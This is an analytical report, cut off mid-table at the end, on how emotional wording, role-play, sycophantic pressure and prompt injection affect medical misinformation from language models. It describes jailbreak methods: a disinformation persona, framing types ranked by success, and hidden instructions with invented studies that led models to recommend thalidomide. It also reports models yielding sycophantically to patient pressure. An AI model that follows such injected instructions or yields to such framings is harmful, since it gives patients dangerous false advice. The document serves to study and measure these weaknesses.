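# Emotional appeals as a jailbreak: how emotionally charged prompts affect medical misinformation from language models

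## What emotional jailbreaks are and how their effect on medical answers is measured

An emotional jailbreak is a prompt that uses emotion or social tone to get a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. In medicine, that content is misinformation, which is false content whatever the intent, or disinformation, which is false content made to deceive. The prompt may plead, describe the writer's distress, warn of a terrible outcome or simply be very polite. Published results differ on whether such wording works, partly because the experiments measure different things.

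Over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to a count by its developer, OpenAI, reported in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). Some of them are presumably frightened when they write and are not trying to trick the chatbot.

### How a model comes to refuse

To build a language model, developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* defines a language model by this stage, called pretraining. The finished model writes an answer in the same way, predicting one fragment of a word after another until the response is complete, as *Assessing the research landscape and clinical utility of large language models* describes. Nothing in this procedure checks facts. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health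 misinformation*, traces much false health content to this process, because the model produces plausible language and a false sentence in good medical style can be plausible.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about measles, it might add three more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses. Training on human feedback usually follows, in which people compare answers and the model is shifted towards the ones they preferred. Refusal training uses much the same methods. Developers collect harmful requests and train the model to refuse them, sometimes with the help of written rules.

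This training produces a learned tendency that does not hold in every case. Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *FreakOut-LLM*, a study of stressful text and refusals, repeat two explanations that Wei and colleagues gave in 2023. One is that training a model to be capable and follow instructions conflicts with training it to be safe, and a prompt can lead the model to favor the former. The other is that safety training covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do, so an unusual request may fall outside it. Human feedback may add another weakness. People tend to like being agreed with, and Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SycoEval-EM*, suggest that training on approval can therefore reinforce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

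### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. Software can find some jailbreaks automatically by trying one ending after another for a prompt until the model stops refusing. Others use persuasion techniques from social science. Emotional jailbreaks are closer to persuasion and require no technical skill.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get past the developer's safeguards to obtain forbidden output, whereas a prompt injection slips instructions into the model's input that change what it does for its user. Often a third party has planted these instructions in a document, web page or image, and the user is the victim, as when a stranger's instructions steer the answer to a patient's question about a scan. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues,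 2026), a review of 33 studies, gives hidden instructions in images as an example.

A frightened patient may also pressure a model without meaning to attack it, for example by repeatedly asking for a scan that they believe is necessary but that guidelines advise against. Peng and colleagues call this legitimate patient pressure and distinguish it from intentional exploitation. The word "jailbreak" fits this case poorly, though the model may give the same bad answer.

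### Kinds of emotional framing

Emotional framing covers several different kinds of wording that add feeling or social tone to a prompt without changing the facts or the task.

The mildest emotional appeals are courtesy and rudeness. A prompt may include "please" and "thank you", or insults and commands. These are emotional only in a loose sense, since a person can type "please" without feeling anything, so a result about politeness is weak evidence about the effects of distress.

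Pleading and personal distress are emotional appeals in the ordinary sense. The writer begs for help or describes their own suffering. Appeals to fear of consequences are similar, but they emphasize what will happen if the model does not help, or if people ignore some danger. Peng and colleagues simulate a fearful patient who dwells on catastrophic outcomes and insists that only the requested treatment or test will bring peace of mind.

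Emotional background is emotionally charged text that has nothing to do with the request. Kuznetsov and colleagues placed first-person stories of an ambush or a hurricane in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message, and then sent a harmful request in plain words. These stories count as emotional appeals only in a loose sense, because nobody in them asks the model for anything.

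Many experiments mix emotional appeals with tactics that are hardly emotional. Peng and colleagues tested fear alongside four other tactics: stories about what friends or earlier doctors did, stubborn repetition with challenges to the doctor's judgment, confident assertion that the matter is already settled, and citation of supposed studies. The repetition expresses some frustration, but it works mostly through persistence. *Say It Differently* (2025), a study of linguistic style in jailbreaks, ranks fearful, curious and compassionate wording among the most effective, though curiosity is at best a borderline emotion. An average across such a mixture cannot be attributed to emotion alone.

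### Four ways of counting a bad answer

The claim that antibiotics cure the common cold is false, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Four kinds of experiment could use this claim.

- The *compliance rate* is the share of requests for false content that the model fulfils. Researchers ask 100 times for a leaflet promoting antibiotics for colds, and the model writes 70 of them: 70%.
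- The *acceptance rate* is the share of false claims shown to a model that it treats as true. Researchers present 100 versions of the claim and ask for a verdict, and the model endorses five: 5%.
- The *acquiescence rate* is the share of simulated consultations in which a model grants a medically unjustified request after pressure. A simulated patient with a cold demands antibiotics in 100 conversations, and the model, playing the doctor, prescribes them in 40: 40%.
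- The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests of any kind that a model answers harmfully. The leaflet is now one item among 100 requests, most of them about other harms, and the model answers three harmfully: 3%.

All four figures could describe the same model. A model can classify the claim as false almost every time and still write the leaflet, because following a request to write something does not require agreeing with it. Similarly, prescribing antibiotics for a cold in the simulated consultation does not show that the model "believes" they are the right treatment. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, each model playing a doctor had the relevant guideline in its instructions, and the patient pressed it over ten exchanges. A failure there means the model did not hold its position under repeated pressure, which a single true-or-false question cannot detect.

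Emotional wording may move two of the measures in opposite directions. A plea attached to a request for a leaflet gives the model a reason to help. The same appeal attached to a claim the model is asked to review may make the claim look suspect. Emotional arguments lowered acceptance of claims in the largest benchmark of that task.

Attack success rate is the measure most easily misread as a medical result. Kuznetsov and colleagues used AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) sorts these requests into misinformation, disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information. Suppose ten of the 520 concerned health. A model that went from refusing all ten to fulfilling all ten would raise its overall attack success rate by less than 2 percentage points.

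Studies also score answers differently. The automatic classifier that Kuznetsov and colleagues used counts only unambiguous harmful compliance, so a vague answer passes as safe. Peng and colleagues had three language models vote on each consultation. Under their rules, a rude refusal with no alternative treatment counts as "inappropriate rejection", which does not affect the acquiescence rate even though the consultation is poor.

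### How large is a rise?

If a model gives 2 harmful answers per 100 neutral prompts and 4 per 100 emotional ones, the rate doubles, which is a relative rise of 100%. The absolute rise is 4% minus 2%, or 2 percentage points. The odds ratio compares the number of harmful answers divided by the number of harmless ones in each condition. These odds are 2/98, or 0.0204, for neutral prompts and 4/96, or 0.0417, for emotional ones, so the odds ratio is about 2.04. All three measures are correct, but headlines will probably report the relative rise.

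The table sets this case beside two other invented ones.

| Harmful answers per 100, neutral then emotional | Relative rise | Percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 4 | 100% | 2 | 2.04 |
| 40, then 42 | 5% | 2 | 1.09 |
| 40, then 80 | 100% | 40 | 6.00 |

Doubling the rate of harmful answers can thus mean two more per hundred or forty more. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates only when harmful answers are rare, and is much larger when they are common. The real figures from Kuznetsov and colleagues resemble the first row. Attack success was 1.58% after neutral text and 2.61% after stressful text, a relative rise of 65.2%, an odds ratio of 1.67 and a difference of 1.03 percentage points. Starting rates also complicate comparisons between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and proprietary ones, which users can reach only through the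 developer's product or programming interface.

Detecting small differences requires large samples. With only 100 prompts in each condition, a difference between 2 and 4 cases could easily be due to chance. Kuznetsov and colleagues could detect a gap of one percentage point because they had 10,400 neutral responses and 26,000 stressful ones. Joshi, Sharma and colleagues complain in *Sticks and Stones* that many claims about model behaviour rest on fewer than 50 observations per condition.

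### Why the control must be neutral and equally long

Emotional wording makes a prompt longer, and extra text can change an answer regardless of its content. Comparing prompts with and without emotional wording therefore tests the effects of emotion and length together. To separate them, a study can also test neutral text of about the same length. Kuznetsov and colleagues used neutral passages about two-chamber legislatures and vacuum cleaners, which averaged 203 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with about 200 for the whole set of texts.

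The measured effect of the stressful stories depends on the control. Attack success in the experiment was 1.81% without any added text, and the stressful stories raised it by 0.80 percentage points, a relative increase of 44%. Compared with the neutral passages, the increase was 1.03 points, or 65%. The difference in attack success between the two controls could easily be due to chance.

Without a control that adds irrelevant but unemotional text, an experiment cannot separate the effect of emotion from the effect of off-topic material. Joshi and colleagues compared positive, negative and neutral framings of reasoning problems in 28,000 trials with five models from 2026. Results for the positive and negative framings differed by only 0.04 percentage points. Both were 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral, but the drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers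 then tested irrelevant text without emotion, and the results were consistent with any off-topic material slightly lowering performance. They added this control after seeing the main result, so that explanation needs further testing. The problems also did not involve medicine or refusal.

The clinical facts must also stay the same across the prompts being compared. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* warns that changes of tone or urgency may change a medical recommendation even when those facts are the same. This is hard to test because expressions of distress tend to add clinical information. A patient who writes "I'm terrified, it's the worst headache of my life" has added a symptom that a careful doctor would act on, so a model may be right to change its advice in response.

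### The starting level without emotional wording

Chatbots often give poor medical information even without emotional pressure. Nicholas Tiller, of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center, and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025 and published the audit in *BMJ Open* on April 14, 2026, HealthDay (2026) reports. Two experts in each field rated the answers. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. An answer was "problematic" if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or harm.

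That figure should be read with the study's method and date in mind. The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all fields where misinformation is common, and the researchers wrote them to push the models towards bad advice. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* notes that the researchers acknowledge this may have overstated the problem. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The models were also old by the time of publication. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists ChatGPT 3.5, a version from November 2022, among them.

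The models refused only two of the 250 questions. This is unsurprising, because questions such as "Does 5G cause cancer?" ask for information and contain nothing that models are trained to refuse. The audit therefore measures ordinary inaccuracy, which differs from all four rates above, so its 49.6% figure cannot serve as the baseline for a jailbreak experiment. It does show how inaccurate answers can be even without an emotional appeal.

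Other audits report very different rates of flawed answers. Draelos and colleagues found problematic answers to patients' requests for advice in 21.6% of cases for Claude and 43.2% for Llama, as cited in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski asked four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination, and the share of correct answers ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini (*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, 2026). On the narrow topic of a wrist injury, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers from newer systems, none of them potentially harmful. The questions differ too much for these numbers to form a trend,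 but they are consistent with Nan's caution that findings on earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones.

### The state of the evidence

Chang and colleagues searched the literature up to September 23, 2025 for tests of how well language models hold up in medical tasks when inputs are misleading, hostile or merely varied. From 9,440 records they kept 33 studies, six from 2024 and 27 from 2025. At the time of the search, 17 of these were preprints on a single server. The studies differed so much that the reviewers did not try to pool the results, so the review gives no overall failure rate.

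Their main finding is that only 11 of the 33 studies clearly used situations that a practising clinician might plausibly meet. Three were mixed and 19 were not plausible, in 15 cases because the test relied on an intent to deceive that would not arise in real clinical work. This is a less serious problem for jailbreak research, because somebody who wants a disinformation leaflet is not a clinician, and a test of that request ought to look like misuse. The criticism matters when researchers apply a failure rate from a hostile test to ordinary patients.

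The review barely covers emotional framing. Its four categories of test are misleading prompts, adversarial prompts, varied clinical context and removing parts of a prompt, and none is specifically for emotional tone. Only one of the 33 titles contains the word "affective", and that study is about predicting an eye disease in premature infants. Nearly all the studies judged a model's response to a single isolated prompt, whereas a worried patient who gets an unwelcome answer will usually write back.

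## Emotional wording in requests to write health disinformation

Asking politely can make a model more likely to write disinformation, and asking curtly can make it less likely. The main evidence is *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025), a University of Zurich study that collected 19,800 social media posts from four OpenAI models. The experiment is narrower than its title suggests, because it varied how polite the request was but did not test fear, distress or pleading. Its newest models date from June 2023.

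### How the Zurich experiment worked

Each prompt began with a profile of Sam, a fictional character who enjoys spreading disinformation, followed by an instruction to produce a social media post that Sam might write on a given topic. Only the instruction changed with the tone. The neutral version was a plain command, the polite version was a courteous question, and the impolite version told the model that the user was in a hurry.

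Every request in the experiment asked the model to write as somebody else, which is a common way around refusals. The neutral rate therefore measures how often role-play with a plain command worked. The researchers did not test a plain request with no character, so the experiment can only show what tone adds to a jailbreak that already works fairly well.

Most of the eleven topics concerned health, such as vaccine safety, masks and homeopathic treatment for cancer, but they also included climate change, evolution and the flat Earth. The headline rates pool all eleven, so they do not measure health disinformation alone. If the researchers divided their 30 runs evenly, each combination of model, tone and system prompt produced 1,100 posts.

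Two authors independently fact-checked every post. They disagreed on fewer than 1% of posts and settled these by discussion. A post counted as disinformation if it contained at least one false or misleading statement, while refusals and accurate posts counted as failures. The resulting compliance rate is generous, because a mostly accurate post with a single error counts as much as one that is entirely false.

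The two newer models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, sometimes added a warning that the post was disinformation. These posts still counted as successes, which is sensible because a malicious user can delete the warning. A figure caption in the 2024 preprint, *Emotional Manipulation Through Prompt Engineering Amplifies Disinformation Generation*, lists some disclaimers as failures, but the rates are the same in both versions, so the authors probably corrected the description and not the count. Other disclaimers advised readers to consult a health professional, which made a false post look responsible.

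### How much the tone changed

The table gives the share of requests that produced disinformation. The newer models appear twice because the researchers tried two system prompts, which they called the neutral and helpful personas.

| Model and persona | Neutral | Polite | Impolite | Polite minus neutral (points) | Impolite minus neutral (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 67% | 79% | 59% | +12 | −8 |
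| davinci-003 | 86% | 90% | 44% | +4 | −42 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, neutral persona | 77% | 94% | 28% | +17 | −49 |
| gpt-4, neutral persona | 99% | 100% | 94% | +1 | −5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, helpful persona | 96% | 96% | 94% | 0 | −2 |
| gpt-4, helpful persona | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

(The polite rate for davinci-002 is 79% in the paper's abstract and 78% in its results.)

With the neutral persona, gpt-3.5-turbo complied with 77% of requests in neutral wording, 94% in polite wording and 28% in impolite wording. Compared with neutral wording, the odds ratio for compliance was about 4.7 for polite wording and about 0.12 for impolite wording. The relative rise from polite wording was only 22%, because the rate with neutral wording was already high.

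Rudeness thus had a much larger effect than courtesy in both this model and davinci-003. The more striking result is that rude requests often failed, although the title emphasizes amplification. A plain command already produced disinformation from gpt-3.5-turbo about three times in four.

### Why gpt-4 cannot show amplification

Because gpt-4 complied with 99% of neutral requests, a ceiling effect limited any increase from a change of wording to one percentage point. If politeness multiplied gpt-4's odds of compliance by 4.7, as it did for gpt-3.5-turbo, its compliance rate would rise to 99.8%, which rounds to the reported 100%. If politeness had no effect, the rate would stay at 99%. This difference of less than one point is too small to distinguish strong amplification from none in this experiment.

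With neutral wording, gpt-4's rate was already 99%, so it had more room to fall than to rise. Impolite wording lowered it by 5 points, compared with 49 points for gpt-3.5-turbo, but the odds ratios were similar, at 0.16 and 0.12. That similarity is uncertain because the 99% is rounded. A true neutral rate of 98.5% would give gpt-4 an odds ratio of 0.24, and a rate of 99.5% would give 0.08. The researchers also did not find gpt-4's drop statistically significant.

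High baseline compliance also limits other medical experiments. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to act on illogical claims about equivalent drugs and found compliance rates of up to 100% without any emotional pressure. To detect whether emotional wording increases compliance, researchers need requests that a model refuses fairly often.

### One wording for each tone

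The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo to write the polite and impolite instructions. They first asked the model whether it was more inclined to fulfil polite requests, and it replied that it was. They then had it rewrite the neutral instruction as a polite version likely to be fulfilled and an impolite version unlikely to be fulfilled.

This procedure avoids relying on the researchers' own idea of politeness, but it mixes tone with expected compliance, because the model may have changed anything it associated with refusal. The neutral and polite instructions ask for an example of a post, whereas the impolite one asks for the post itself. An example sounds slightly more educational, which could matter to a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The impolite instruction also adds urgency, which is different from rudeness.

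The experiment used only one wording for each tone, so accidents of wording could not average out as they would tend to with several. Its 1,100 posts per condition give a precise estimate of how a model responds to those particular sentences, but they are weak evidence of how it responds to polite or impolite sentences in general.

The significance tests raise a smaller doubt. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if tone made no difference. Vinay and colleagues describe only one type of analysis, and with groups of equal size, it should give larger gaps smaller p-values. Yet they report p = 0.0016 for the 11- or 12-point rise in davinci-002 and p < 0.0001 for the 4-point rise in davinci-003. The second value may belong to davinci-003's much larger drop under impolite wording. Davinci-003's small rise under polite wording is best treated as unproven.

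### The assigned persona mattered as much as the tone

The older davinci models took only a prompt, but gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 also needed a system prompt. The researchers first used a system prompt with a helpful persona, expecting it to increase compliance. Compliance rose, but tone then made almost no difference. They suspected the persona was hiding the effect of tone, so they switched to a neutral one that described the model only as an AI assistant. With the neutral persona, gpt-3.5-turbo complied less often when requests were impolite.

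The paper's abstract gives only the neutral-persona figures for these two models. Trying a second set-up is reasonable in exploratory work, but the abstract omits that the first, which used a helpful persona, showed almost no effect from wording. For impolite requests to gpt-3.5-turbo, changing the persona from neutral to helpful raised compliance from 28% to 94%. Under the neutral persona, changing the wording from impolite to polite raised compliance by the same 66 points.

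It is also unclear what the helpful persona was, because the methods section gives a one-line description of a helpful assistant, while the results section describes an assistant helping researchers who combat disinformation. If the models received the second description, the prompt gave a legitimate-sounding reason to write false posts, and the high compliance may have little to do with helpfulness. If they received the first, the absence of a tone effect is a more serious problem for the paper's conclusion, because many real applications use a similar description.

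### Is politeness emotion?

Vinay and colleagues argue that politeness regulates the emotional tone of human conversations and can be used to manipulate people. That fairly describes some human behavior, but the polite prompts contain only courtesy, which is emotional in a loose sense at best.

In the preprint, Vinay and colleagues wrote that the newer models display some form of "emotional intelligence" and that AI, much like humans, is vulnerable to emotional prompting. The published version drops the claim about emotional intelligence and describes the models as responding probabilistically to patterns in language. This is the better reading, since the results would look the same if the models had learned that, in their training text, polite requests tend to get helpful answers.

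*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), a later study, matches wording to emotion more closely. It puts a short first-person sentence expressing happiness, anger, fear, sadness, surprise or disgust before a medical exam question and leaves the question and answer options unchanged. Each emotion has one version written by a person and a much more intense one written by GPT-4o. For fear, the human version expresses worry and GPT-4o's expresses terror. The study does not test compliance with disinformation requests, because the model is asked only for the right answer. Its design could be used with such requests, however, and would separate fear from courtesy, which the Zurich experiment does not do.

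The title's claim therefore holds only for politeness, in some older models under one persona.

### Do these models tell us about present ones?

All four models are old. OpenAI had already retired davinci-002 and davinci-003 by the time the paper appeared, and the versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4 date from June 2023. The researchers worried that newer models complied more often than older ones, which might suggest the problem would keep growing.

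Later results are mixed. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* tested models with repeated requests for medical disinformation with supporting references. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 produced nearly everything requested, and a GPT-4o reasoning model, reached through Microsoft's Copilot, produced disinformation in 35 of 50 cases over four rounds. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, ChatGPT and Claude resisted every type of prompt, but four other platforms did not.

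The baseline compliance rate thus ranges from almost zero to almost 100%, depending on the system and the request. Polite wording cannot raise the rate in a model that always complies, and it may have no effect on one that always refuses. The Zurich figures cannot predict the effect of tone in models between these extremes, because safety training has changed since 2023 and an odds ratio from one model may not apply to another. They are still a reason to test for the effect in current models, preferably with many wordings.

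### Fear did worst in an audit of health jailbreaks

Fear-based prompts had the lowest success rate in an audit by Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*. They used GPT-3.5 to write 109 jailbreak prompts about three false claims: that COVID-19 vaccines are linked to mpox, that the pandemic was a hoax, and that colloidal silver, a liquid containing silver particles, is safe for vulnerable groups such as babies.

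The team sent each prompt three times to GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and collected 981 responses. They counted an attack as successful if the response contained any explicit misinformation. The success rate was 89.0% for Llama, 85.9% for GPT-3.5 and 80.7% for Gemini.

The researchers also sorted the prompts into nine types after writing them. The table shows the four most successful types and the least successful one.

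| Type of framing | Prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked documents and scientific proof | 15 | 94.3% |
| Alternate realities and perspectives | 32 | 90.6% |
| Conspiracies and political control | 5 | 89.0% |
| Government reports | 5 | 84.7% |
| Crisis narratives | 6 | 59.3% |

Crisis narratives described emergencies in which an unproven treatment was the only solution, or used fear to encourage quick, uncritical action. Some relied on personal testimony. The success rate of crisis narratives was 35 percentage points lower than that of prompts about leaked documents, which appealed to the authority of secret evidence. Hussain and colleagues suggest that personal stories failed because models may detect that they can't be verified.

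This result is a counterexample to the idea that more emotion always makes a better jailbreak, but the evidence is thin. Six prompts, each run three times on three models, gave 54 responses, of which about 32 succeeded. The repetitions are not independent, so a different set of six prompts could easily give another rate. The prompt types also differ in story as well as tone.

The high overall rates also need caution, because the team kept revising failed prompts until more than 100 had worked against the target model, GPT-3.5 in the initial trial. The audit therefore shows how often successful jailbreaks work again or transfer to other models, not how often an average attempt succeeds. Even on GPT-3.5, the prompts failed about 14% of the time when the researchers reran them.

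Gemini scored all the responses, including its own. The researchers had compared its scores with a human annotator's on 20 responses, and the two agreed every time on whether a response contained misinformation. Agreement across all the criteria was 85%, partly because Gemini counted one agreeing statement as validation of the whole claim. A sample of 20 is large enough to reveal a very inaccurate judge but too small to rule out an error rate of several percent.

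Hussain and colleagues also compared 96 of their jailbreak prompts with 96 health-related messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT. The real messages used more verbs associated with asking for help, while the jailbreaks tended to contain demands for validation. The jailbreaks also had a more varied vocabulary, but they were shorter, and short texts tend to score higher on this measure. If the difference holds in larger samples, a frightened person's ordinary question may look quite different from a deliberate attack.

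In another part of the audit, Gemini checked 2,476 Reddit posts for misinformation and flagged 160. The researchers judged 20 of those to be false alarms, at least six of which were posts describing the writer's own experience with a medicine or vaccine. A model can therefore flag personal testimony even when the writer makes no false medical claim.

### Prompt injection succeeds without emotion

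An attacker who can alter a model's input may not need an emotional appeal. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues ran a controlled simulation of 216 conversations between patients and models, with no human participants.

The researchers wrote 12 clinical scenarios, ranging from treating diabetes with ginseng to treating nausea in pregnancy with thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. They tested three small proprietary models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an injection and three times without, for a total of 108 conversations in each condition.

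Every conversation had six turns. The patient described a complaint, and in the injection condition the researchers added hidden instructions to the patient's message at the third turn. They counted a success if the model gave an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation at the fourth turn, and they checked at the sixth whether the bad advice persisted.

Some injections adapted to the patient's situation and made a doubtful treatment seem reasonable. For most of the more dangerous treatments, the researchers added invented meta-analyses or guidelines. Both methods rely on apparent medical relevance or authority rather than pleading or distress.

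Injection succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 control conversations (3.7%). With injection, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave unsafe advice in every conversation. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

The bad advice lasted until the sixth turn in 69.4% of the injected conversations. The models differed more on this measure, with rates of 86.1% for Gemini, 83.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 38.9% for Claude. Measuring only at the fourth turn would have missed much of Claude's ability to recover.

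One of the headline figures is probably mislabelled. The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36 conversations) for scenarios with extremely high potential harm. But the paper places five scenarios in that category, which makes 45 conversations, and four in the "high harm" category, which makes 36. The two labels seem to have been swapped, in which case the correct figure for extremely high harm would be 42 of 45, or 93.3%. The error, if it is one, does not affect the conclusion.

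In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario with larger models, using code that added hidden instructions to the patient's first message. The attack succeeded in five of five conversations with GPT-5, five of five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the control conversations produced the recommendation. The attack was therefore possible against leading models of the time, but these samples are too small to establish how often it would work, since even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of only about 50%.

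Results outside health also suggest that the 94.4% figure may not hold for newer systems. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, hid instructions in documents that models had to grade. Over roughly 40,000 trials, the hidden instructions had negligible effects on most frontier models, although Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to some long ones. GPT-4o mini, which Lee and colleagues also tested, was highly susceptible.

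Where the injected text appeared may explain part of the difference between the two studies. A model grading a paper can treat the document as material to assess and ignore commands inside it. In the medical simulation, the hidden text was part of the patient's own message, so there was less to mark it as untrustworthy. The fabricated evidence also provided a medical reason for changing the advice.

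The 94.4% rate for injection and the 94% rate for polite requests to gpt-3.5-turbo come from different tasks, so neither the rates nor their increases from baseline can be compared directly. The increase was 91 percentage points for injection and 17 for politeness.

### The missing test of emotion combined with injection

No study located for this report combines emotional framing with prompt injection in healthcare scenarios and also compares open-weight with proprietary models. There are therefore no measurements to show that the two techniques strengthen each other in medicine. Lee and colleagues tested prompt injection without emotional framing and included no open-weight models. Vinay and colleagues tested the effect of tone, but they did not use prompt injection and tested only OpenAI's models.

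Two other studies are closely related. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes an automated method for attacking medical models that includes emotional strategies. Its instructions recommend combining strategies for stronger attacks, so a false premise or an appeal to authority may contribute as much as emotion to a successful attack. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) examined how users' misinformation affects answers and found that an assertive tone had the greatest impact. Proprietary models were more accurate to begin with but more influenced by definitive, authoritative misinformation. However, an assertive tone is different from a distressed one, and the misinformation came from the user, not from hidden instructions.

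A proper test would need four conditions: neither technique, emotion alone, injection alone, and both together. Suppose the rates of unsafe advice in the first three were 10%, 20% and 40%. These are invented numbers, but they show why "the effects multiply" is ambiguous:

- If the increases in percentage points add up, the combined rate is 10 + 10 + 30, or 50%.
- If the odds ratios multiply, it is 60%.
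- If the rates themselves multiply, emotion doubles the rate and injection quadruples it, which gives 80%.

A result of 60% would thus be more than additive in percentage points but exactly multiplicative in odds. Researchers would need to choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise they could find an interaction by changing the scale.

Tests of emotional wording would also need models that don't already give unsafe advice every time. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave it in every injected conversation, so adding a plea could not have raised the rate. Claude 3 Haiku's refusals in the thalidomide scenario leave more room for an effect, but three attempts are far too few to measure one.

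A test could put the emotional wording in the patient's own message to find out whether frightened people are more vulnerable to someone else's prompt injection. It could instead put the wording in the hidden instructions, which would show whether an emotional appeal helps the attacker.

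## False medical claims backed by an emotional argument

Language models are less likely to accept a false medical claim when an emotional argument accompanies it, according to the largest benchmark of that task, *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2026). A plain warning of medical consequences may be an exception, because it slightly raised acceptance. The models in this benchmark judged other people's claims, whereas those in the Zurich experiment wrote false posts themselves.

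### How the benchmark worked

Omar and colleagues took false claims from three kinds of text, which *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes in some detail:

- *Discharge notes.* These came from a database of real intensive-care records. Two physicians inserted one false recommendation into each note.
- *Social media posts.* Physicians picked 140 examples of misinformation from more than 760 posts on two public forums.
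- *Vignettes.* Physicians wrote 300 short clinical cases containing misleading claims, and two physicians validated them.

One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior authors, explains in HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* that the advice sounds harmless but could kill a patient who follows it instead of going to an emergency room.

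The researchers presented each claim with a neutral prompt and with ten prompts built on logical fallacies, including appeals to emotion, authority and popularity, as well as personal attacks, circular reasoning and slippery-slope arguments. In Science-Based Medicine's examples, the neutral prompt asks the model to check a recommendation for errors, and the authority version adds that a clinician with over 20 years' experience endorses the recommendation. The researchers rephrased every template several times, so their results depend less on the exact wording than those of Vinay and colleagues, who used one wording per tone.

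Only one in eleven versions appealed to emotion. HCPLive reports that each scenario appeared in neutral and emotionally charged language, and readers could take this to mean that half the prompts were emotional.

The models judged whether a text contained medical misinformation and, separately, whether it contained a logical fallacy. The acceptance rate comes from the first judgment. The fallacy was in the prompt, but University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* mistakenly defines it as a flaw in the model's own reasoning.

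### Nine models or 20?

Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, refers to nine models and more than a million prompts. Most other accounts, including *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a scholarly paper that cites the study, give 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20 models and more than a million prompts.

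The detailed results fit 20 models better than nine. HCPLive reports 158,000 neutral prompts, which is 7,900 for each of 20 models but does not divide evenly by nine. Multiplying 158,000 by the eleven versions gives 1.738 million, and asking two questions about each brings the total to 3.476 million. "More than a million" could therefore be the number of prompts before doubling for the second question. This reconstruction assumes that every model received the same prompts.

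It does not explain the number nine. In a summary, Kakalou (2026) describes the benchmark as covering nine models and more than 1.7 million outputs from 1,000 emergency cases with varied sociodemographic details. That design does not match the benchmark's, but it resembles that of an earlier paper by Omar and colleagues on sociodemographic bias in medical decisions. The press office may have carried the number over from that paper, but this is a guess.

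### How often the models accepted false claims

With neutral prompts, the models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 cases, or 31.7%. The table compares this rate with those for the three fallacies for which HCPLive or Medical Brief gives an exact figure. The differences for authority and the slippery slope, and all the odds ratios, are calculated from these rates.

| Wording | Acceptance rate | Difference from neutral (points) | Odds ratio |
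|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.7% | | |
| Appeal to authority | 34.6% | +2.9 | 1.14 |
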